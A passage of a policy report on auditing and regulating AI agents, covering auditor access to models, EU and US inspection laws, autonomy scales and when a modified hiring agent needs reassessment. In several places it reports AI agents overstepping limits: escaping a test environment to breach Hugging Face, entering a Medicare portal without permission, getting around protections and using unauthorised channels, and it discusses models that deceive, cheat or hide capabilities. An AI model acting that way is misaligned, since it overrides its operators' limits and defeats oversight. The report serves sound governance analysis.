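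These scores fell sharply for kinds of lie the probe had not trained on. With the most access and data, the average was 0.99 for the kind it had trained on and 0.67 for the others. For one of those other kinds, more access made detection worse. In the training examples, a prompt had told the model to deceive, so the probe may have learned to detect the effects of that instruction. An auditor with excellent access could still be poor at detecting lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

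The study helps more with how to set access rules than with what those rules should be. Its classifiers had only five inputs each, and its language models gave single replies rather than carrying out long tasks as agents do. The researchers did not test access to weights or training data, which both matter to Casper and colleagues' argument. Still, the results suggest that it would be unwise to require the same access for every audit. A regulator investigating the hiring agent might do best to demand thousands of queries and some proof that the answers are genuine, while someone investigating deception would have more reason to ask for activations.

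### Legal routes to the internals

Five existing or proposed routes would let outsiders examine a model. They differ in how much access an inspector gets and in who decides whether the inspector is competent.

| Route | What the inspector examines | Who vouches for the inspector | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model, including activations and gradients where appropriate | The developer, which has to choose qualified evaluators | Voluntary for developers |
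| EU AI Office | Potentially everything the developer's staff can reach, including the weights | The European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Materials, records, staff and systems that the work reasonably requires | The US Commerce Department, through a licence | A bill |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company's models and practices | The evaluator itself | A leaked draft, which Anthropic says it will revise |
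| S. 2938 | Code, training data, weights and other details, on request | The US Energy Department, which would run the programme | A bill |

A developer that signs the EU Code has to bring in independent evaluators as well as run its own tests. The Code makes exceptions for models that are no riskier than one already assessed, and for developers that search early and find nobody qualified. After release, the developer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the developer initially decides whether an evaluation needs access to the model's activations.

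The AI Office can overrule that decision by appointing independent experts to examine the model. If the developer refuses them access, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office can appoint experts for this purpose only in limited circumstances. The hiring agent's vendor doesn't have the model's weights, so the national authority that supervises the agent would have to ask the AI Office for information about the model.

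The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation for routine inspections. The verifier would report its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A developer that withheld access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

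The bill does not mention activations, and it leaves the verifier and the developer to argue about what is "reasonably necessary". The verifier has to describe every material limit on its access in its report, so any refusal would be visible. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its methods for approval and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if technology made those methods obsolete, or if it failed to identify that models it had verified were not safe enough.

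Anthropic's draft contains no such licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to tell it about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

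That prediction is plausible because the developer would choose its evaluator. The draft prohibits payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. The omission is also odd, since Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends standards for evaluators and "sufficient access to frontier models". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft left out some of what the company would ultimately like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

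Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the most direct power to inspect in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Developers of systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over any material the programme requested for its work. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would look for "scheming behavior", which includes a system hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Weights and training data could help testers detect it.

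However, the bill bans deployment only if a developer fails to take part or hand over material. A developer whose model tested badly would receive a formal report and could still release the model. The duties also extend to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, which might include a hiring vendor that trained an adapter for one. The vendor could hand over the adapter but not the developer's weights.

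### What developers reveal voluntarily

Without a legal right to inspect an agent's internals, outsiders depend on what companies publish or agree to show them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, gives the best overall picture of what companies publish. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published internal safety test results and 23 had no information about third-party testing.

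A company may have run tests even where the index has a gap. It may have shared the results privately with customers, or kept them secret so that attackers could not use them. But an employer choosing between two hiring agents cannot compare them using test results it has not seen.

Some developers let selected outsiders see much more. Anthropic says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. For an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see.

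An inquiry at OpenAI was much more restricted. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the breach, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports that they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

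The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome evaluators inside their offices. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions. Conditions are worth agreeing on before an incident, because a company under investigation has an incentive to narrow the questions.

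### Trade secrets

Developers have secrets to protect. A competitor that learned how a company filtered its training data or structured its model could save months of work. Even ordinary API access can let outsiders work out some of a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a rival model on its outputs. An auditor who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

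Supervised access on the developer's premises addresses most of the concern about exposing trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require compliance auditors to work on site and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. The developer could also impose security rules on licensed verifiers, but only if the rules were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting secrets. An auditor checking for bias against job applicants with career gaps could run tests on the developer's computers and leave with the results, without taking the weights or the training recipe.

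A company can protect its secrets by watching auditors to make sure that nobody copies the weights. However, supervision can turn into control if the company also chooses the auditors' questions, which mostly protects the company itself. The inquiry at OpenAI had both restrictions, so it is weak evidence that letting auditors work on company premises is enough.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended its cuts to reports as protecting confidential information. Readers of an edited report can't tell whether the company removed details of its training method for a good reason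 or removed a result because it was embarrassing.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting officials read the verifier's full report while allowing the company to redact the published version for specified reasons. If the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the new AI security official in the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. This seems a fair compromise, although the public would have to trust officials to object.

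### Stolen weights

Stolen weights are a bigger worry than a leaked report because nobody can take them back. Every organisation with a copy of the weights is another target. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. The key did not expose anyone's weights, but the theft shows that attackers take an interest in auditors.

This objection is strong against S. 2938, which would let the Energy Department demand a copy of the weights from every covered developer. A collection of the most capable American models would be a very attractive target, although the department already guards nuclear weapons secrets and is unlikely to be careless.

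The objection is much weaker when evaluators work on the developer's own computers, where they can read activations, calculate gradients and even train a temporary copy of the model without taking the weights away. The remaining danger is that an evaluator abuses this access, as a dishonest employee could. Developers already manage the risk from employees by checking them and logging what they do, and could apply the same measures to evaluators.

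### Independent of whom?

The auditors with the deepest access tend to be those whose independence is easiest to question. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news, and one who works in the developer's offices for months may come to share its views.

The FRONTIER Act responds with standard rules from financial auditing. A compliance auditor and a developer could not have financial interests in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on its findings. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources, and the government could order a further assessment to check whether an earlier result can be reproduced. The bill would also shield a licensed verifier from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless it committed wilful misconduct. This protection should attract organisations that could not afford such a claim, but it leaves loss of the licence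 as the main penalty for careless work.

Evaluators who are independent of companies may still be biased. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about the dangers of AI. Such an evaluator might exaggerate a risk, just as one with industry ties might play it down. Publishing the methods and letting a second team repeat the work would expose either bias better than asking about the evaluators' beliefs.

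Government inspectors face pressure too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. The official who would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would also work in the Commerce Department. A government that wanted a favourable finding could appoint someone who licensed only lenient verifiers. State attorneys general answer to different voters, so giving them the full reports, as the bill allows, would make this harder to hide.

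### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Developers say that deep access endangers their secrets and weights, while auditors say that shallow access makes them miss serious faults. The experiment on borrowed models could test both claims if its teams worked under three arrangements: a very large allowance of API queries, supervised work with activations at the developer's offices, and a full copy of the weights in a secure laboratory. To measure how well each arrangement protects secrets, organisers could plant a few people in the teams to try to smuggle out a harmless marked file.

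If supervised teams found about as many faults as those with a full copy, there would be little reason to send weights to a government department. If the API teams matched the others at finding bias but not deception, a law could require query access for bias audits and access to activations for deception audits. If all three groups did poorly, that would suggest spending more on better methods before arguing further about access.

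The argument over licensing needs a different test. Licensed and self-certified evaluators could examine the same faulty model without knowing that others had it. The developer would pay some of them, and a public fund would pay the rest. If the self-certified evaluators paid by the developer approved the model much more often than the others, Bullock's prediction would be right. Anthropic could offer one of its retired models for the test.

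## How autonomy decides which rules apply

How strict a governance framework's rules are often depends on an agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person. Few employers would ask to see a model's activations before letting an agent propose interview times, but many would want strong evidence before letting it reject 400 applicants overnight, even though the model may be the same. Frameworks define autonomy differently, so a hiring agent can count as barely autonomous under one set of rules and highly autonomous under another.

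### Five uses of the word

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy", which Recital 12 explains as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. Almost any agent meets this condition. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, not on how autonomous it is, but Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's level of autonomy.

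Elsewhere, autonomy is a risk factor. IMDA's framework for Singapore says the risk from an agent's actions depends on their scope, whether someone can reverse them, and how autonomous the agent is. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives one reason in *Data protection and privacy risks*: the more agency an agent has, the harder it is for users to specify fully what they want. A recruiter who asks for "strong candidates" leaves much more to interpretation than one who asks for a list of applicants with forklift licences.

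IMDA also treats autonomy as something the deployer sets, through the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. The vendor could give the hiring agent a detailed procedure to follow or tell it to use its own judgement. The framework describes four degrees of human involvement.

| Degree of human involvement | What the person does | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A recruiter approves each score, email and booking |
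| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can take over at any time | A recruiter approves each change to an applicant's record |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in when something fails | A recruiter approves rejections |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work afterwards | A recruiter checks a sample of decisions each month |

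Singapore treats an agent's autonomy separately from its action-space. The action-space depends on whether the agent's tools reach only a sandbox (an isolated test area), the company's own systems or outside services, and on whether the agent can change data or only read it. The separation is useful because an agent can be highly autonomous and nearly harmless, for example if it never asks permission but can only read job advertisements. An agent that operates a whole computer can do almost anything a person could do with a browser, so a single careless approval may do serious harm.

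The AI Act uses autonomy again as a ground for designating a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. Point (e) of the criteria in Annex XIII covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Designation brings the developer extra duties, no matter how cautiously its customers use the model. Including tools in the criteria is awkward because the vendor of a product built on the model often chooses them, so the same model might have access to a calendar in one product and a command line in another.

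In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban systems based on what they can do. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it.

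Sanders and Casar also want to ban systems that show any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two: the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

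None of these five traits is called autonomy, but several would help a system act outside human control. The Senate bill S. 2938 is more explicit. It would create a federal testing programme that must assess systems able to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Sanders and Casar would go beyond testing and make it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a listed trait.

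### The scales that researchers use

Singapore's four degrees draw on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), in which Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role:

1. As an **operator**, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a **consultant**, the user supplies knowledge and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them.
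4. As an **approver**, the user decides only at risky or pre-arranged points.
5. As an **observer**, the user watches and can stop the agent.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability and the environment it works in. A very capable model can therefore run at the lowest level and a weak one at the highest. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would state an agent's level.

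The hiring agent would be hard to certify because its autonomy level varies by task. The recruiter is an approver for rejections but only an observer for scores and interview bookings. If the agent asked her which qualifications mattered before it ranked anyone, she would be a consultant too. A certificate with a single level might list "approver" and give false reassurance, because nobody approves the scores that largely determine whom the agent proposes to reject.

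*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity is how complicated the agent's goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it works well. Together, the grades form an "agentic profile".

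The hiring agent would probably have intermediate autonomy, since it works alone until it reaches a rejection. Its efficacy is considerable, because it can affect someone's livelihood even though it acts only through software. Its goals are moderately complex. For example, it may work out that it needs to request a missing certificate before ranking an applicant. Its generality is low because it only recruits, although the model inside it could do many other jobs.

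The scales give different answers when the agent changes. The table assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Change to the hiring agent | Singapore's two axes | Feng and colleagues' levels | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may reject applicants without approval | Autonomy rises | The approver becomes an observer | Autonomy rises |
| The vendor adds a web browser | Action-space grows | No change | Efficacy rises, and perhaps generality |
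| The employer also uses it to write staff appraisals | No change unless it needs new tools or permissions | No change | Generality rises |
| The vendor installs a much more capable model | No change | No change | Goal complexity and generality may rise |

A change of model is the hardest change for a regulator to handle. An employer could truthfully report that the agent's tools, permissions and approval steps had not changed, even if the new model could carry out much longer plans and find ways around obstacles that had stopped the old one.

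### Permission and ability

Autonomy can mean permission (how far an agent may go before a person has to act) or ability (how far it could get if nobody stopped it). Singapore's degrees and Feng's levels describe permission, while Annex XIII and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mainly cover ability. Recital 12 of the AI Act includes both. Combining them does little harm in a broad definition, but it would be a problem in a rule that had to determine whether strict or light duties apply.

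Permission is a practical basis for a deployer's duties because the deployer can set it and check it. The employer can read the approval settings and then try to make the agent send a rejection without approval, and doesn't need the model's weights or even the developer's cooperation to do so.

However, the setting may not describe what happens. If a recruiter approves 300 rejections without reading them, the agent is effectively making those decisions. This can affect which law applies as well as the quality of the decisions. The GDPR limits solely automated decisions, which gives an employer a reason to claim that a person is involved even when she only clicks a button. The override rates and response times that IMDA recommends tracking would be better evidence of her involvement than the setting.

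Permission also limits an agent only if the controls work. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal without permission. A permission-based scale would have missed the agent's ability and tendency to go further than it was allowed, which were what mattered in that case.

Ability is a better basis for the developer's duties, because the developer has to test a model before anyone chooses its settings and has to plan for people who will ignore those settings. But ability is harder to measure, and it depends on more than the model itself. Testers can't tell how well a model would manage a month of recruitment if it can only answer questions, so they have to connect it to tools and memory, and the results depend partly on how well they do that.

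A rule based on ability can also cover harmless uses. Suppose the model in the hiring agent can deceive people, but the employer only lets the agent propose interview times. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the employer might still be deploying a banned system. Tighter permissions might not help, because the ability would remain in the model. The outcome would depend largely on how courts decided whether a system "displays" a trait.

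Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use, citing the sponsors' own statement in a press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. This is a strong objection to the drafting but a weaker one to the aim, because the sponsors believe that current systems are already too dangerous to leave to company policy. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But if the bill bans any system that can deceive a person, it is hard to see which advanced language models would remain legal.

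The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, went further in their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer would then have to judge what its model could become as well as what it can do now. That makes some sense for a model with published weights, which anyone can modify, but much less for an employer that rents access to a model it cannot modify.

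It would be sensible to base deployers' duties on what they permit an agent to do, and developers' duties on what the model is able to do. An employer would then answer for letting the agent reject job applicants unsupervised, and the developer for releasing a model that was good at escaping supervision. The employer should have to consider the model's ability only as far as the developer or vendor has given it enough information to do so.

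### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven legal and policy texts with technical documentation from six AI developers and conclude that autonomy is not "a 'level' or a slider". A language model that only writes text reads its input, produces an answer and stops, whereas an agent runs in a loop of reasoning about the task, acting through a tool and observing the result. In their view, autonomy begins with that change in structure, so the AI Act and the American NIST framework are wrong to describe it as a matter of degree.

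Osmond and Jego note that a very advanced model used only to write text has no agency, while an older, smaller one has a lot if it runs in a loop and can change a database. A rule aimed at the most advanced models could therefore miss a risky agent. They also warn that if regulators define agentic AI as only the top levels of a scale, they exempt lower-level systems that already plan and carry out several steps. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. Under that definition, the hiring agent could contact thousands of applicants without counting as agentic AI.

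But a loop can run with very different amounts of supervision. A recruiter might approve every action the hiring agent takes, or the same software might send 400 rejections before anyone arrives at work. Both versions have the same structure, but a sensible regulator would treat them differently. Osmond and Jego's definition of agentic AI refers to "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

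They are also too confident in arguing that an agent's system prompt and the tools it can use strictly limit its purpose. That is reasonable for tools, but prompts are much less reliable, as the purchasing experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* showed.

The loop is still a good test of whether a system should count as an agent, because an engineer can check for it without estimating how autonomous the system is. But it can't determine how strict the rules for that agent should be.

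### Measuring permission and ability in the same unit

Regulators could directly compare autonomy as permission with autonomy as ability if they measured both as the number of consequential actions an agent takes between human checks. Permission would be the number the controls allow, and ability, for an employer's purposes, would be the number the agent can complete with an acceptable risk of serious error.

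If each action has a probability $e$ of a serious error, and the employer accepts a probability $r$ of at least one error between checks, the longest acceptable run is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-r)}{\ln(1-e)}$$

Suppose testing shows that the hiring agent makes a serious error in 0.5% of its emails, and the employer accepts a 10% risk of at least one such error. The formula gives a limit of 21 emails. If the controls let the agent send 400 overnight, the chance of at least one serious error is about 87%, so the agent is allowed to send far more emails than it can send reliably. The employer could require a check after every 21 emails, or improve the agent until it could safely send more.

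The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often won't be. An agent that misreads the job criteria at the start may reject all 400 people for the same wrong reason. Testers should therefore measure whole runs as well as single actions.

Regulators worried about dangerous abilities need a different figure, one that shows what a model can do at its best. A model that completes a long cyberattack in only 2% of attempts would be useless to an employer, but a criminal who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. METR's "time horizon" falls between a measure of reliability and a measure of best performance. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in about half of its attempts.

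Testers could measure how much each meaning of autonomy matters by running several models at each of Singapore's four degrees, with the same tools and tasks, and counting serious errors and attempts to exceed permissions. If stricter supervision reduced harm by about the same amount with every model, regulators could set deployers' duties by permission alone. If a more capable model caused much more harm at the same setting, the rules would also have to account for ability, and a change of model could justify stricter supervision.

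The test should use real recruiters with realistic workloads, since tired reviewers approve too much.

### The UK regulator's position

Under UK data protection law, greater autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said on 8 October 2026 that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes data protection compliance as a minimum threshold for all developers and deployers. If an employer's hiring agent read medical notes it didn't need, the employer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had chosen to open them.

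This is a sound principle, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. It also fits Osmond and Jego's argument that excessive access to personal data results from poor access controls, not from an agent broadening its own purpose. The employer may be unable to predict every step the agent takes, but it can withhold the medical notes.

The ICO is also looking at developers. Neely (2026) explains in *AI agents* that the regulator has approached Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute with enquiries, following reports that agents got around protections during tests, communicated through channels they were not authorised to use and reached outside systems. These enquiries have not led to any penalties or findings of breach.

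The principle is harder to apply to what a model learned in training, because an employer can cut off the hiring agent's access to a file but not to information in the model's weights. The ICO acknowledges that current training practices make complying with data protection law technically difficult. For example, Heaton notes that it is still unclear how someone could have their details removed from a model already trained on them. The ICO is raising the limits of the law with the government.

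The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence, closing on 20 November, to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents. If the code requires stronger safeguards for more autonomous agents, its drafters will have to decide whether an employer needs new safeguards when it gives an agent a more capable model but no new permissions.

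## When a changed agent needs a new assessment

After someone assesses an agent, it can change in other ways besides getting a more capable model. The hiring agent's vendor will edit the prompt and add tools, the employer will adjust settings, and the agent will keep adding to its own notes. Requiring a new assessment after every change would make the vendor hesitate to fix small faults, but if no change required one, the original assessment would soon be out of date.

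### Six kinds of change

- **Retraining or a model update** changes the weights and can affect anything the agent does, including how often it cheats, as peralice's comparison of two Claude versions showed.
- **An edited prompt** leaves the weights alone but can still have a large effect, as rewording a rule did in the purchasing experiment.
- **A new tool** expands the agent's action-space.
- **Accumulated memory** changes what the model reads before it acts.
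- **Wider permissions** let the agent do more with the tools it already has, or act without approval.
- **Drift** is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody decided on. Memory can cause it, and so can a change in the agent's surroundings. For example, the agent's rankings may get worse because more applicants now use AI to write their CVs.

When someone edits a prompt, adds a tool or widens a permission, there is a date for the change and a person to ask about it, but nobody can identify the day on which a year of accumulated notes made the hiring agent a different one.

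### The AI Act's test

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a research centre, works through the definition. A change to a high-risk system qualifies if:

1. it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service;
2. the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that the system meets the Act's requirements;
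3. it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The modified system then counts as a new one. If someone other than the original provider made the change, that person or company becomes the provider. Article 43, in the European Commission's official text, requires a new assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the system. So an employer that modifies its copy of the hiring agent can't avoid the assessment by keeping that copy to itself.

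A change of purpose is sometimes easy to recognise. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It is less sure about a retailer that only extends the system to every job it advertises. The purpose is still recruitment, but a system tested on shop assistants may rank accountants poorly.

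The effect on compliance is harder to judge, partly because the Act's wording varies. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, while Recital 128, which explains the rule, refers to one that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any model update fits the recital's wording. Under the article's narrower wording, the vendor would have to test the updated agent to find out whether it needed a new assessment.

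CERRE suggests that official guidance focus on new functions that create or increase risks, and on significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. It draws on the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guide to EU product rules. As a rule of thumb, that guide treats a modification as substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and requires new protective measures.

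A new assessment may also require less testing than the first. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests of anything the modification didn't affect. If the vendor changed only how the agent books interviews, it could probably reuse its earlier evidence on how the agent reads certificates. It could probably reuse less after switching to a new model, which may affect everything the agent does.

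### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment if it plans for the change in the original assessment. Article 3(23) exempts foreseen changes to any high-risk system. Article 43(4) specifically exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

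The exemption might cover the hiring agent's memory. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could apply to an agent that writes notes and acts on them while its weights stay fixed. Nannini and colleagues count memory as a form of adaptiveness under the Act, but Article 43(4) doesn't mention memory, and no court has settled the point.

It is also unclear how specific a plan has to be. The vendor could write that it "will update the model from time to time", which would cover almost anything. A more useful plan would let the vendor adopt a new version only if fewer than 2% of the rankings on a fixed set of test applications changed, and the score difference between applicants with and without career gaps did not grow. An authority could check whether the vendor had followed this plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically,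 since a broader initial assessment reduces the number of later ones. But a broad assessment should require more evidence, because the vendor is vouching for versions of the agent that do not exist yet.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

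The main difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the device changes, while the hiring vendor, which assesses its own agent, would approve its own plan. This makes a vague plan much more dangerous in the vendor's case.

Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The risk system's provider retrains it on newer patients, as the plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. But the ward system was tested with the old ratings, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen if the hiring agent passed its scores to an employer's separate system for setting starting salaries.

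### Singapore's triggers and the rules for models

IMDA's framework for Singapore recommends that organisations decide in advance what will start a review. It suggests four kinds of trigger:

- **technical**, such as a model update or a modified tool;
- **environmental**, such as a new business context;
- **performance**, such as odd behaviour or worse results;
- **regulatory**, such as new compliance requirements.

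The organisation then sorts the changes by risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may get a lighter review. Material ones, such as model updates or adjustments to the agent's autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical ones, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate new risk assessment.

These triggers cover some problems that the AI Act's test may miss. If applicants' use of AI makes the hiring agent's rankings worse, it is hard to say that anyone has made "a change to an AI system". Worse results would still trigger a review under Singapore's framework, but that framework is voluntary and its categories overlap. Because hiring decisions are high-stakes, an employer could classify a small edit to the agent's prompt as either minor or critical.

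Other rules apply to changes in the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the AI Act does not specify which changes create a new general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which fill this gap, a company that modifies a model may become its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The small adapter that the hiring vendor might train on past hiring decisions would fall far below that threshold. It could still change who gets an interview, so the test for the whole system matters more to applicants.

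The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US Congress, would add the computing power used in any later substantial modification of a model to that used in its original training, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A model trained with $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations and then substantially modified with another $0.2 \times 10^{26}$ would therefore pass the bill's threshold of $10^{26}$. The bill leaves much of the definition of "substantial" to a new AI security official, who would have 180 days to issue criteria. Those criteria would determine when a modified model needs a new transparency report.

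### Five changes to the hiring agent

The table applies the AI Act and Singapore's framework to five changes. The Act's rules will cover the hiring agent from December 2027.

| Change | New assessment under the AI Act? | Review under Singapore's framework | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor refines the prompt | Probably not, unless the rankings shift significantly | Minor, so a lighter review | The vendor |
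| The vendor adds an email tool that can contact former employers | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it | Yes, but the level is unclear | The vendor, and the employer if it checks the tools |
| The developer updates the model | Unclear | Material, so a full review | The developer, and the vendor if it tracks versions |
| The agent stores a year of memories | Unclear | Only if someone detects a problem | Possibly nobody |
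| The employer stops requiring approval before rejections | Probably, unless the vendor assessed that setting | Material, and arguably critical | The employer, but perhaps not the vendor |

**The refined prompt** shows the weakness of classifying changes by type. Correcting a spelling mistake and adding a preference for "uninterrupted experience" are both prompt edits, but the second could exclude many parents. The vendor should therefore test the agent on a standard set of job applications after every edit, even if the rest of the review is short.

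**The new email tool** creates new risks, even though the agent's purpose is still recruitment. The agent could tell a candidate's current employer that the candidate is looking for another job, or follow a hidden instruction in a reply. CERRE lists added tools among the changes that may affect compliance. A certificate tied to the agent's tools, like Zhou's, would make this change easy to notice.

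**The developer's update** can make it unclear who is responsible. CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, significantly affecting its accuracy, and concludes that the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated the change. But if the developer updates a model that the vendor rents over the internet, the vendor may not have changed anything itself. The sensible reading of the Act is that the vendor remains responsible for its agent, so it should insist on notice of updates in its contract. A literal reading could make the developer the provider of every hiring agent whose compliance its update affected, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended. In one of IMDA's case studies, the AI team at PwC Singapore watches for model changes and manages the updates itself instead of leaving them to the agent's users.

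**The year of memories** is the case most likely to escape review. The vendor has released nothing new, so no technical trigger applies. Even if the agent's behaviour has changed enough to affect compliance, nobody may have compared December's rankings with January's. IMDA's case study of Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, describes a related problem. The company's agent for filling in security questionnaires gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents. The company fixed this by recording each document's version and expiry date, so the agent used only current ones. The hiring vendor could also give the agent's notes expiry dates, which would limit how far an old mistake could spread.

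**Removing human approval** leaves the weights, prompt and tools untouched, but it may be the most important of the five changes. CERRE includes changes to human oversight among those that can affect compliance. If the vendor's instructions required approval, the employer would also be breaking its duty to follow them. The case is harder if the vendor offers a switch for turning approvals off but never assessed the agent with approvals off, because the vendor may have foreseen the change without checking that it was safe. The vendor also might not hear about the change, since CERRE finds no direct duty in the Act for a third party to tell the original provider about a modification.

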